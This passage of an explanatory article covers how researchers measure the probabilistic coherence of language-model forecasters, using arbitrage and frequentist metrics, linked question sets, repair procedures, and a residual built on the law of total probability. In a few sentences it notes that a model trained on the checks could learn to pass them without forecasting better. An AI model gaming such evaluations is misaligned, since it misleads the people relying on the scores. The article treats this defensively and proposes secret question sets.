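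|p + q − 1| / √( p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001 )

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. The forecaster fails if the result is above 0.129, which corresponds to a 99% confidence test with 400 simulations. The researchers chose this limit to match the one for arbitrage, where a score of 0.01 or more is a failure.

| Answers for A and "not A" | Total | Arbitrage score (fails at 0.01) | Frequentist score (fails above 0.129) |
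|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.041 | 0.288 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.057 | 0.303 |

The second and last pairs both miss a total of 1 by 0.10, and they get the same score under the method Fluri and colleagues used. The last pair scores worse on both new metrics, and almost six times worse on the arbitrage metric. This makes sense, because its two answers imply an 11% chance and a 1% chance of the same event. Someone deciding whether to insure against that event would care far more about this difference than about the one between 50% and 60%.

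The figure of 400 simulations is an assumption, not a measurement of how much any model's answers vary. A model whose answers vary a lot can therefore fail by chance. A model that gives 0.50 and 0.58 every time passes on both metrics, even though the two answers contradict each other.

### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Several of these models forecast both directly and after written reasoning, and the researchers counted each of them as two forecasters. Each forecaster answered 5,000 sets of linked questions, except o1-preview, which answered 500 because it was expensive to run.

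All of them were often inconsistent. By the arbitrage metric, o1-mini failed between 18% and 66% of the sets, depending on the check and the source of the questions. It failed more than half of the negation sets.

Newer models have long since overtaken all of these. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most of the models tested did very well on two simple consistency checks: whether they gave mutually exclusive outcomes compatible probabilities, and whether they rated an outcome at least as likely as another that implied it. But both checks compared outcomes of a single event, where staying consistent may be easier than across separately written questions. Filbry and colleagues still found frequent violations in Gemini 2.5 Pro when each question had its own chat, and Andrews and Sarkar found incoherence with a test that covers a complete set of events.

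To see whether consistency predicts accuracy, the researchers compared each forecaster's average violation on a check with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Arbitrage, forecasting sites | Arbitrage, news | Frequentist, forecasting sites | Frequentist, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | **0.92** | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
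| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

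The highest figure, 0.92, warrants some caution because it is the best of forty. But the two conditional checks have correlations of at least 0.69 in every column. The "or" and "and-or" checks are poor indicators of accuracy, and the negation check's correlations have opposite signs for the two sources. The conditional checks may do better than the negation check because a forecaster can pass the negation check by always answering 50%, but needs some idea of how one event affects another to pass the conditional checks.

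The correlations also come from few forecasters, 14 for the questions from forecasting sites and 12 for the news questions, and several of these are the same model with a different prompt. More capable models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting. For comparison, the models' error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, had correlations with the Brier score of 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. The ten consistency checks combined had higher correlations for both sources, though with so few forecasters the difference could be luck.

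### Questions about 2028

The researchers also had GPT-4o write 900 questions that would be settled by or in 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before January 2028. They turned these into 3,000 linked sets, 300 for each check. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before answering, it failed 49% of the negation sets and 66% of the conditional sets, but only 7% of the consequence sets.

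Using these results to judge a model's long-range accuracy means assuming that a correlation found on questions settled within months also holds over several years. The researchers call the results the best available proxy for long-term forecasting ability but attach many caveats. They note that because the questions had no answers when they were written, a model whose training data includes them does not learn any answers. A developer could still train a model specifically to pass the checks, so the researchers suggest keeping part of any future set secret.

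Other researchers have since used the 2028 questions to study how training affects consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compared a small open model, Qwen3-8B, before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. On average, arbitrage violations fell by 15% and frequentist violations by 4%. Arbitrage violations fell by 75% on the "and" check, but the model became less consistent on negation.

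### Repairing a forecast

If consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, perhaps making a forecaster consistent would make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with *ArbitrageForecaster*, a procedure that adjusts the answers of an existing model. With the negation check, it has four steps:

1. A language model writes the opposite of the original question.
2. The existing model answers both questions separately.
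3. The procedure calculates the prices that would guarantee a bettor the largest profit against those answers. These prices are consistent with each other.
4. It returns the new price for the original question as the forecast.

If the model gives 60% to A and 60% to "not A", ArbitrageForecaster returns 50% for A.

ArbitrageForecaster's forecasts can still be inconsistent. Suppose a model gives 0.50 to a question, 0.60 to a rewording of it and 0.70 to a rewording of the rewording. ArbitrageForecaster answers the original question by combining 0.50 and 0.60, which gives about 0.55. It answers the first rewording by combining 0.60 and 0.70, which gives about 0.65. The researchers therefore also ran the procedure on its own output, up to four times. They estimate that four rounds with all ten checks would cost about $2,500 per question, even with the cheap GPT-4o mini, so they tried only the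 negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. For expected evidence, they adjusted each forecast four times in a row, with a new related event each time, instead of running the procedure on its own output.

The table shows GPT-4o mini's average arbitrage scores on the news questions. Lower is better in every row.

| Measure | No repair | Repaired on negation | Repaired on paraphrase | Repaired on both | Repaired on expected evidence |
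|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

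Each repair reduced violations of the check it used. But repairing negation more than doubled the violations of the conditional check and made those of the "and" check almost six times as large. This can happen if, for example, a model gives A 20% and "not A" 80%, but gives "A and B" 10% and "not both" 50%. The first pair is consistent, so A stays at 20%. The second pair is not, so the repair raises "A and B" from 10% to 25%. That makes "A and B" more likely than A, which breaks the conjunction rule that the original answers obeyed. The repair causes this because it adjusts each question together with its opposite and never compares "A and B" with A.

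The worse Brier score does not contradict the theorem that some coherent forecast always beats an incoherent one. The theorem is about the total score for all the questions in a set, while the researchers measured accuracy on the original questions only. Suppose a model gives 0.80 to A and 0.60 to "not A", and A happens. The repair changes the answers to about 0.62 and 0.38. This lowers the combined squared error from 0.40 to 0.29 but raises the squared error on A from 0.04 to 0.14, because the repair averages a good answer with a bad one.

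The repair based on expected evidence did better, lowering the average violation on all ten checks and slightly improving the Brier score. The researchers had expected this because the repair makes the forecast take account of a second event that might affect the first. They still consider the evidence unclear. The share of negation sets that failed rose from 43% to 53%, even though the average violation fell. They suggest comparing this repair with simply asking the model to think about the related questions before it answers.

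An earlier experiment suggested that improving a model's consistency on one check might not improve it on others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together, strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrase.

Training models to be consistent could cause the same problem, since a model might learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing the checks at random, or having a second model look for checks that the first is likely to fail. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) trained models with a penalty for answers that allow arbitrage. The models became more consistent and got more facts right than a control model. However, the training also directly rewarded accurate probabilities, for both the original statements and their negations.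 The researchers trained another model without the arbitrage penalty and found that this reward accounted for a meaningful share of the improvement on negation.

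## Betting against fifteen models: a test of a whole set of answers

Checks that compare two answers at a time cannot detect the error when a model gives each of three candidates for one office a 0.40 probability of winning. Andrews and Sarkar instead bet against all of a model's answers at once. They measure incoherence by the *arbitrage profit*, the largest profit a bettor could guarantee.

To keep this profit finite, they limit the stakes to one contract in total. Against the three candidates, the best plan is to sell a third of a contract on each. The bettor collects $0.40 and pays out at most a third of a dollar, which guarantees a profit of about 0.067 per unit staked.

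Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found this kind of error in Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text. They gave it 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three (for example, one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither), and asked each question in a separate request. The sum of Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by only 0.064 on average, but its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14. A bettor who sold a third of a contract on each label would make an average of 0.047 per item, whichever labels were correct.

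### Finding the best bets

The general method starts with a list of *atoms*, the most detailed outcomes that the questions can distinguish. The election has four atoms, one for a win by each of the three candidates and one for a win by anyone else. An *incidence matrix* records whether each event happens in each atom, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Event | Stated probability | A wins | B wins | C wins | Someone else wins |
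|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B wins | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C wins | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Profit from selling a third of each** | | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.400 |

Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, Mᵢⱼ the matrix entry for event i and atom j, and bᵢ the bettor's stake on event i, positive for buying and negative for selling. The bet costs bᵢpᵢ and pays bᵢ if the event happens, so the bettor's total profit in atom j is

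Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

The bettor chooses the stakes that maximize the lowest of these profits, while keeping Σᵢ|bᵢ| at or below 1. This is a linear program, because the profit in each atom is a sum of stakes multiplied by fixed numbers, and standard software solves it quickly. The solution also helps locate the contradiction, since the bettor puts money on the answers that conflict.

Andrews and Sarkar illustrate this with an unusually incoherent set of answers about a stock's return on the next trading day. The model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one standard deviation, and 0.8167 to either one happening. The last number should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. The bettor buys a third of a contract on each of the two events for $0.2611 in total and sells a third of a contract on the combined event for $0.2722.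 The payouts cancel whatever the return is, so the bettor makes a profit of $0.0111.

The arbitrage profit is also the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent set. More exactly, it is the smallest number d for which some coherent set lies within d of every answer. For the three candidates, lowering each probability from 0.400 to 0.333 restores coherence, and no smaller change would. In symbols, where π is a probability distribution over the atoms, the distance is

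min over π of maxᵢ |Σⱼ Mᵢⱼπⱼ − pᵢ|

The guaranteed profit cannot exceed this distance. Suppose a coherent set lies within d of every answer and its probabilities are the true ones. Each bet then has an expected profit of at most d times its stake, so all the bets together have an expected profit of at most d. A guaranteed profit can't be higher than the expected profit.

Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem from game theory to show that the bettor can always reach d. In their argument, an opponent chooses the distribution over atoms to keep the bettor's expected profit low. If the opponent chooses first, the best choice is the distribution closest to the model's answers. The bettor then puts the whole stake on the answer furthest from that distribution and expects to gain exactly d. The theorem implies that the bettor does just as well when choosing first.

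A profit of 0.01 means that to make the answers coherent, at least one must move by a full percentage point, but none has to move by more. An excess shared among more answers produces a smaller profit. If a model gives 0.60 to both an event and its opposite, the total is 1.20, the same as for the three candidates, but the profit is 0.10 rather than the candidates' 0.067. Adding questions to a set can raise the profit but never lower it, so comparisons are fair only between models that answered the same questions.

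The distance does not measure how badly calibrated a model is. Suppose a model gives 0.60 to both an event and its opposite in half of cases, and 0.40 to both in the other half. Every pair is 0.10 from the nearest coherent pair, but the average answer to each question is 0.50, which could match the overall frequencies exactly. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) describes a case in which the average distance is three times the miscalibration that anyone could prove from the answers.

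### Fourteen questions about a stock

In the main experiment, each prompt listed a stock's returns on the previous 60 trading days, divided by their standard deviation, and asked about the next day's return on the same scale. Andrews and Sarkar divided that scale into four ranges, called atoms: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. The atoms can form 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible: the four atoms themselves, six pairs and four sets of three. The prompts included the real dates but not the company's name, and each question went to a separate session.

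The sample covers two stocks on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025, or 100 stock-days. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave 345,500 of the 365,100 answers, and the other fourteen models gave the rest. GPT-OSS-120B answered the basic questions five times and was the only model to answer variations on them. Andrews and Sarkar chose it partly because it had seemed particularly coherent in early trials, so the effects of changing the prompt may differ for other models.

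Even GPT-OSS-120B was often incoherent. Betting against it made an average profit of 0.0021, and the profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding cannot explain this, because the models gave four decimal places, and rounding to four places changes an answer by at most 0.00005.

Some of the incoherence may come from bad counting. The three answers in the earlier example, 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The prompt listed 60 past returns, so the model probably counted how many fell in each range. It probably also miscounted, because 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49. If a model reported past frequencies, miscounting one day in one of the 14 answers would create a profit of 1/120, or 0.0083. One such mistake in every four sets would be enough to produce GPT-OSS-120B's average.

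### Coherence and accuracy across the fifteen models

The other models included several versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as well as models from Google, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. Each answered the 14 questions once for every stock-day. Andrews and Sarkar found that the models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy:

| Measure | Lowest average | Highest average | Pairs of models with a clear difference |
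|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit | 0.0021 | 0.1994 | 101 of 105 |
| Brier score | 0.1966 | 0.2157 | 32 of 105 |

Betting against GPT-OSS-120B earned the lowest profit, and betting against Mistral Small 3.2 earned the highest. To make a typical set of Mistral's answers coherent, at least one answer would have to change by about 20 percentage points.

The Brier scores are close together because the next day's return is very hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve centred on zero, a forecaster who knew the curve and nothing else would score about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. Accuracy on these questions is therefore weak evidence of which model is better, unless the sample is very large. Coherence does not depend on the outcomes, so luck in the stock market does not affect comparisons of coherence.

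More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between profit and Brier score was 0.91, where 1 would mean the models came in the same order on both measures. Paleka and colleagues had also found a positive correlation, using individual checks. Part of the correlation follows from how the measures are defined, because an incoherent set of answers always has a coherent alternative with a better Brier score. For a set with a profit of 0.1994, the nearest coherent alternative would score at least 0.0028 better, about a seventh of the gap between the best and worst models. Andrews and Sarkar warn that some models' training data may extend past the dates in the sample, which could have improved their accuracy.

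### Questions that link two stocks or two days

GPT-OSS-120B's answers were less coherent when the questions linked different events. For each date, Andrews and Sarkar showed the model the past returns of two stocks and asked the 14 questions about each stock. They also asked for the probability of each of the 16 combinations of ranges, such as both stocks falling by more than one standard deviation. Including those 16 answers raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the profit in the basic test. Questions that linked several days also raised the profit.

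Since extra questions can never lower the profit, the researchers ran another comparison in which every set had eight questions. Each set asked for the probabilities of stock A's four ranges, plus four probabilities involving both stocks. In a "linked" set, those last four covered every way A could land in one particular range, one for each range of stock B, so they had to sum to the probability of A's range. In a "dispersed" set, each of the four involved a different range of A and only had to be no higher than that range's probability.

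The linked sets allowed a larger profit, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days. The model didn't necessarily answer linked questions worse. An inequality can still hold despite small errors that would break an equation, so the same inaccuracies are more likely to produce a contradiction in a linked set.

### Coffee, gut feelings and a phone battery

Small changes to the prompt also affected coherence. In separate runs, Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast. Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, including one about having had coffee and another about a phone battery at 70%. Incoherence rose most with a note expressing optimism about the stock and with one that disclaimed any knowledge of forecasting, then gave a gut feeling of around 70%. Such details could make the incoherence about ten times as large.

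A model could reasonably treat optimism about a stock as weak evidence that it will rise, but since the same note accompanied all 14 questions, its answers should then have changed consistently. A number like 70% can instead pull every answer towards it, even when the events are mutually exclusive. If each answer moved one-twentieth of the way towards 0.70, the probabilities of the four ranges would sum to 1.09 instead of 1. A bettor could then guarantee a profit of at least 0.0225, about eleven times the usual profit against GPT-OSS-120B. In ordinary use, different people add different remarks, which could make the answers even less consistent.

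More relevant information did not always make the answers more consistent either. The profit fell when the prompt stated how many of the 60 past returns were in each range. It rose sharply when the prompt told the model to count them itself, start from those frequencies and then apply its judgment. These results fit the idea that counting errors cause some of the incoherence, although separate sessions may also have applied their judgment differently. Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot.

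The size of the error also depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with its reasoning mode switched off. They first used the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as the next word, which is close to Hofweber and colleagues' proposed definition of credence. The probabilities of "yes" for a statement and its negation had a sum that differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model favoured "no" for both. When Li and colleagues asked the same model to write out its probabilities, the average error was 0.122.

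### One question per session, or all at once

GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when it answered all 14 questions in one prompt. The questions came in random order, so the model had to work out how they were related. Andrews and Sarkar also tried two questions per prompt. Pairing each event with its opposite made the answers more coherent than asking one question at a time. Pairing events that merely overlapped, or that excluded each other without covering every outcome, made them less coherent. Adding a question to the prompt therefore doesn't always improve coherence, but it seems to help when the logical connection is obvious.

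Filbry and colleagues saw a similar drop, but they asked about real political, economic and technological events and counted contradictions instead of measuring a profit. In their single-chat condition, the model could see its earlier answers, whereas GPT-OSS-120B returned all 14 answers together. Since both experiments found a drop despite these differences, the effect probably doesn't depend on stock returns or on one way of presenting the questions.

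Andrews and Sarkar suggest that models can make more coherent forecasts when something prompts them to reason about related events together. This is compatible with Filbry and colleagues' explanation that separate chats have no common representation to draw on. A simpler possibility is that a model that sees all the questions at once chooses probabilities for the four ranges and adds them up. Its answers would then be coherent even if another session would have chosen quite different probabilities. Joint questioning shows that a model can produce a coherent list, but not that people who each ask about one event will get answers that fit together.

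Filbry and colleagues suggest that AI systems for scientific research should keep an explicit record of their beliefs and carry it from one conversation to the next. Andrews and Sarkar propose changing the training instead. Developers usually reward a model for each answer separately, but they could use the linear program to reward the coherence of a whole set of answers. Andrews warns against making coherence the only goal, because a perfectly coherent model could have arbitrary beliefs.

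### Asking the same question five times

Averaging several answers to a question can cancel errors that go in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives an event and its opposite probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50 in one run, and 0.50 and 0.40 in another. A bettor could make a profit of 0.05 from each pair, but none from the averages, 0.55 and 0.45.

When Andrews and Sarkar averaged five runs of GPT-OSS-120B, coherence improved only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. They conclude that randomness is probably not the main cause of the incoherence. In *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles*, He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) similarly argue that if a model makes systematic errors when judging whether claims are consistent, repeating the query does not help, and it may be better to ask different models.

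But the 95% figure does not rule out random mistakes. If the other 5% were scattered at random, about half of the 14-question sets would contain at least one answer that varied. Averaging also does little about rare mistakes. Suppose a model gives an event and its opposite probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 in four runs, but 0.45 and 0.60 in the fifth. Only the fifth run allows a profit, of 0.025, so the average over the five runs is 0.005. Averaging the answers first gives 0.41 and 0.60, which also allow a profit of 0.005. Taking the median answer would remove the mistake, so comparing medians with averages would be a better test of whether rare mistakes are the cause.

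The evidence that random variation alone doesn't explain the contradictions is stronger for Jev. Li and colleagues asked it every question twice and used the differences between its answers to estimate how large the contradictions would be if random variation were their only cause. The actual contradictions were about five times as large.

### Why every session should have the same role

Andrews's advice to give every instance the same role applies to each batch of questions separately, because the rules of probability constrain the beliefs of a single agent. Suppose one instance plays a cautious insurer and assigns a probability of 0.30 to a flood, while another plays an optimistic property developer and assigns 0.90 to no flood. The probabilities add up to 1.20, but this may only show that the model played both roles well.

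Andrews and Sarkar followed this advice by telling the model in every session that it was a probabilistic forecaster. A study can still use many roles if it analyses them separately, as Imannezhad and colleagues did with GPT-5's simulated survey participants.

If a model gives different probabilities to two descriptions of one event, Andrews counts that as a genuine violation, and he recommends including several descriptions of each problem. Rewording doesn't excuse the difference the way a change of role can, because the agent and the event stay the same, whereas a new role changes whose opinion the question asks for.

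The choice of role may still affect the result. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made models' choices between goods much less consistent. That study did not test probabilities, but it is a reason to run a coherence test in more than one role before drawing general conclusions about a model.

### The cost of a complete check

The linear program takes little compute to solve when there are few atoms. Andrews notes that the solving time grows at a manageable, polynomial rate with the number of events and atoms. But the number of atoms can grow exponentially with the number of events. Ten yes-or-no events with no logical connections have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 atoms, 20 have more than a million, and 50 have more than a quadrillion.

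Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of atoms small by building their events from a few ranges. Their 14 basic questions have four atoms, and their longest test covers four days and has 4⁴ = 256. A test covering twenty trading days would have more than a trillion. Checking answers to the questions that users actually ask would be harder, because those questions don't come from a small set of outcomes chosen in advance.

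Conditional probabilities can also be hard to check. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.60 if it is windy and 0.30 if it isn't, but gives wind a probability of 0.50 whether or not it rains. No probability distribution fits all four answers, because the first two imply that wind and rain tend to occur together, while the other two imply that they are independent.

Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, studied this problem for models with many variables. One model might give the probability of any combination of symptoms for each combination of diseases, and another the probability of the diseases given the symptoms. If no probability is zero, the two models are compatible exactly when an equation like the following holds for every two combinations of symptoms, x₁ and x₂, and every two combinations of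 diseases, y₁ and y₂:

P(x₁|y₁) × P(y₁|x₂) × P(x₂|y₂) × P(y₂|x₁) = P(y₁|x₁) × P(x₁|y₂) × P(y₂|x₂) × P(x₂|y₁)

In the weather example, the left side is 0.105 and the right side is 0.03. One failed equation proves a contradiction and is quick to check once found. But the number of equations grows exponentially with the number of symptoms and diseases. Emerson proved that the problem is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method can solve every case quickly. If some probabilities can be zero, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is even harder.

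He and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about claims that are simply true or false. Any two of the claims "Ann is taller than Bob", "Bob is taller than Carl" and "Carl is taller than Ann" can be true together, but all three cannot. In the worst case, a tester who can only ask whether a group of claims is consistent needs exponentially many queries to check a whole collection.

Contradictions are easier to find when they involve only a few claims. A procedure from He and colleagues repeatedly splits an inconsistent group to find a smallest set of conflicting claims, then removes as few claims as it can. The number of queries needed to find one conflict grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. The researchers tested the procedure on groups of 30 factual claims with contradictions added. When Mistral Large had to pick out the largest consistent set in one step, it kept only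 60% of the claims it should have kept, compared with 98% when it used the splitting procedure.

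## Telling contradiction from noise: the law of total probability

When two sessions of a model give conflicting probabilities, the cause may be a lasting contradiction or chance. Most models give slightly different answers when asked the same question again, so a tester needs to know how often this variation alone would break a rule of probability.

### Why one violation proves little

Suppose a model's answers for A average 0.30 over many sessions and its answers for "A and B" average 0.28. These averages obey the conjunction rule. Suppose each answer varies independently around its average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The gap between one answer for A and one for "A and B" then averages 0.02, with a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.071, so "A and B" gets the higher probability about 39% of the time.

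Averaging n answers to each question divides the standard deviation by √n:

| Answers averaged per question | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 26% |
| 25 | 0.014 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.2% |

A single pass is equally weak evidence. If the answers averaged 0.30 for A and 0.32 for "A and B", the contradiction would be real, but one pair of answers would still obey the rule about 39% of the time.

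How much answers vary depends on the model and the task. GPT-OSS-120B rarely changed its answer when Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question. In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) asked models to estimate the populations of small areas of Cook County, Illinois. They ran four models at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to minimise randomness, and each model gave the same answer in every run for at most 24% of the areas.

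One answer can still be a good measurement of what a model believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that inferred a model's belief about a case from many responses, then used that belief to predict the model's other responses. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but it did significantly worse for weak models. Even a good measurement may be too noisy to show whether two beliefs differ by two percentage points.

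Repeating a question also has a limit, because the average of 25 answers settles near the model's average for that wording, and another wording may have a different average.

### One item from start to finish

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated the two kinds of conflict by asking questions in several wordings. His test uses the *law of total probability*, extended from two cases to any number:

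P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

Here z stands for the possible states of a hidden factor, exactly one of which is true. Potash was interested in this law because *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI system that would average its predictions over possible explanations in this way.

In one of Potash's items, the model reads about a textile plant that may close by the end of the year. Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. Three sources have reported on the plant, and each is either careful, with 85% of its reports correct, or careless, with 55% correct. Overall, 65% of sources are careful. The model also sees their records:

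| Source | Past reports that were correct | Current report |
|---|---|---|
| Trokeil | No record | The plant will not close |
| Vigoum Gazette | 1 of 3 | The plant will not close |
| Braedrouth | 5 of 5 | The plant will close |

The hidden factor is whether the Gazette is careful. Potash asks five questions in separate calls: how likely the plant is to close, how likely the Gazette is to be careful, how likely it is to be careless, and how likely the plant is to close in each of those two cases.

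The correct answers follow from the record and are easiest to calculate using odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not.

1. Before any reports, the odds of closure are 0.30/0.70, or 0.429.
2. Trokeil has no record, so its chance of being right is 0.65 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 0.55 = 0.745. Its report that the plant will not close multiplies the odds by 0.255/0.745, or 0.342.
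3. Braedrouth's perfect record makes it 94% likely to be careful, which gives it a 0.833 chance of being right. Its report multiplies the odds by 0.833/0.167, or about 4.98. The odds are now 0.730.
4. If the Gazette is careful, its report multiplies the odds by 0.15/0.85. The result is 0.129, a probability of 0.114.
5. If the Gazette is careless, its report multiplies the odds by 0.45/0.55. The result is 0.598, a probability of 0.374.
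6. The Gazette's poor record leaves a 24% chance that it is careful. This rises to 25.8% once its current report is taken into account, because the other evidence also makes closure less likely than not.

The probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

To be coherent, a model's direct answer only has to match the probability implied by its other four answers. Suppose a model gives closure a probability of 0.36 when asked directly. It also gives the Gazette a 0.30 chance of being careful and a 0.70 chance of being careless, and gives closure a probability of 0.12 if the Gazette is careful and 0.40 if it is careless. Those four answers imply that the probability of closure is 0.30 × 0.12 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.316, not 0.36.

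The *residual* is the gap between the direct answer and the implied one. Potash measures it in log-odds:

r = log(0.36/0.64) − log(0.316/0.684) = −0.575 + 0.772 = 0.197

A positive residual means the direct answer is higher. A residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, but much less near 0% or 100%. On this scale, moving from 1% to 2% counts about as much as moving from 33% to 50%. Potash treats answers below 1% as 1% and answers above 99% as 99%, because an answer of exactly 0% or 100% would make the residual infinite.

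### Separating rewording noise from persistent incoherence

Potash used three wordings for some items, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If a residual changes size and sign with the wording, the answers are unstable, which Potash calls *rewording noise*. If it stays on one side of zero, the model's answers contain a contradiction that asking again will not remove, which Potash calls *persistent incoherence*.

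The invented residuals below show why one wording cannot distinguish them. In the first wording, both models' residuals have an average size of 0.30.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S, item 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Model S, item 2 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.30 | 0.01 |
| Model T, item 1 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
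| Model T, item 2 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.10 | 0.16 |

Potash estimates the rewording noise, σ, by calculating the variance of each item's three residuals, averaging these variances over the items and taking the square root. The noise is 0.10 for model S and 0.40 for model T.

The persistent part comes from the averages in the fifth column. Squaring them stops positive and negative residuals from cancelling, but it also turns leftover noise into apparent incoherence. An average of three noisy residuals still contains noise with a variance of σ²/3, so Potash subtracts that amount:

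persistent residual = √( average of the squared item averages − σ²/3 )

For model S, this is √(0.09 − 0.01/3), or 0.29. For model T, the quantity under the root is 0.01 − 0.16/3, which is negative, so Potash sets the result to zero. Nearly all of S's incoherence is persistent, but there is no evidence of persistent incoherence in T.

Replacing negative results with zero pushes the estimates upwards when the true value is near zero. Potash therefore reports persistent incoherence only if the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

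Potash asked each wording only once, so his "noise" combines the effect of the wording with the variation that would occur if he repeated the same prompt. Andrews would count the effect of the wording as incoherence too. The three wordings are also very similar, and a more thorough rewrite might remove some of the contradictions that Potash counts as persistent.

### Seven models

Potash gave seven models the same 1,590 prompts, each in its own session. The mean residual in the table is the average size of the residual over 90 items in the first wording. The noise and persistent columns come from 57 items asked in all three wordings, and a larger share of these items are of the difficult kinds. Potash advises comparing models on one measure at a time, not comparing the measures with each other.

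| Model | Mean residual | In percentage points | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
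| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual and similar noise, but Gemini's persistent residual is more than twice as large. Averaging several answers should therefore help GLM more than Gemini. But their intervals overlap, so the difference is only suggestive. DeepSeek has a median residual of just 0.013 but is consistently wrong on a few items.

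A fixed correction would not make these models consistent, because a model's direct answer is too high on some items and too low on others. On average, Haiku's direct answers are slightly above the implied ones and Gemini's are slightly below.

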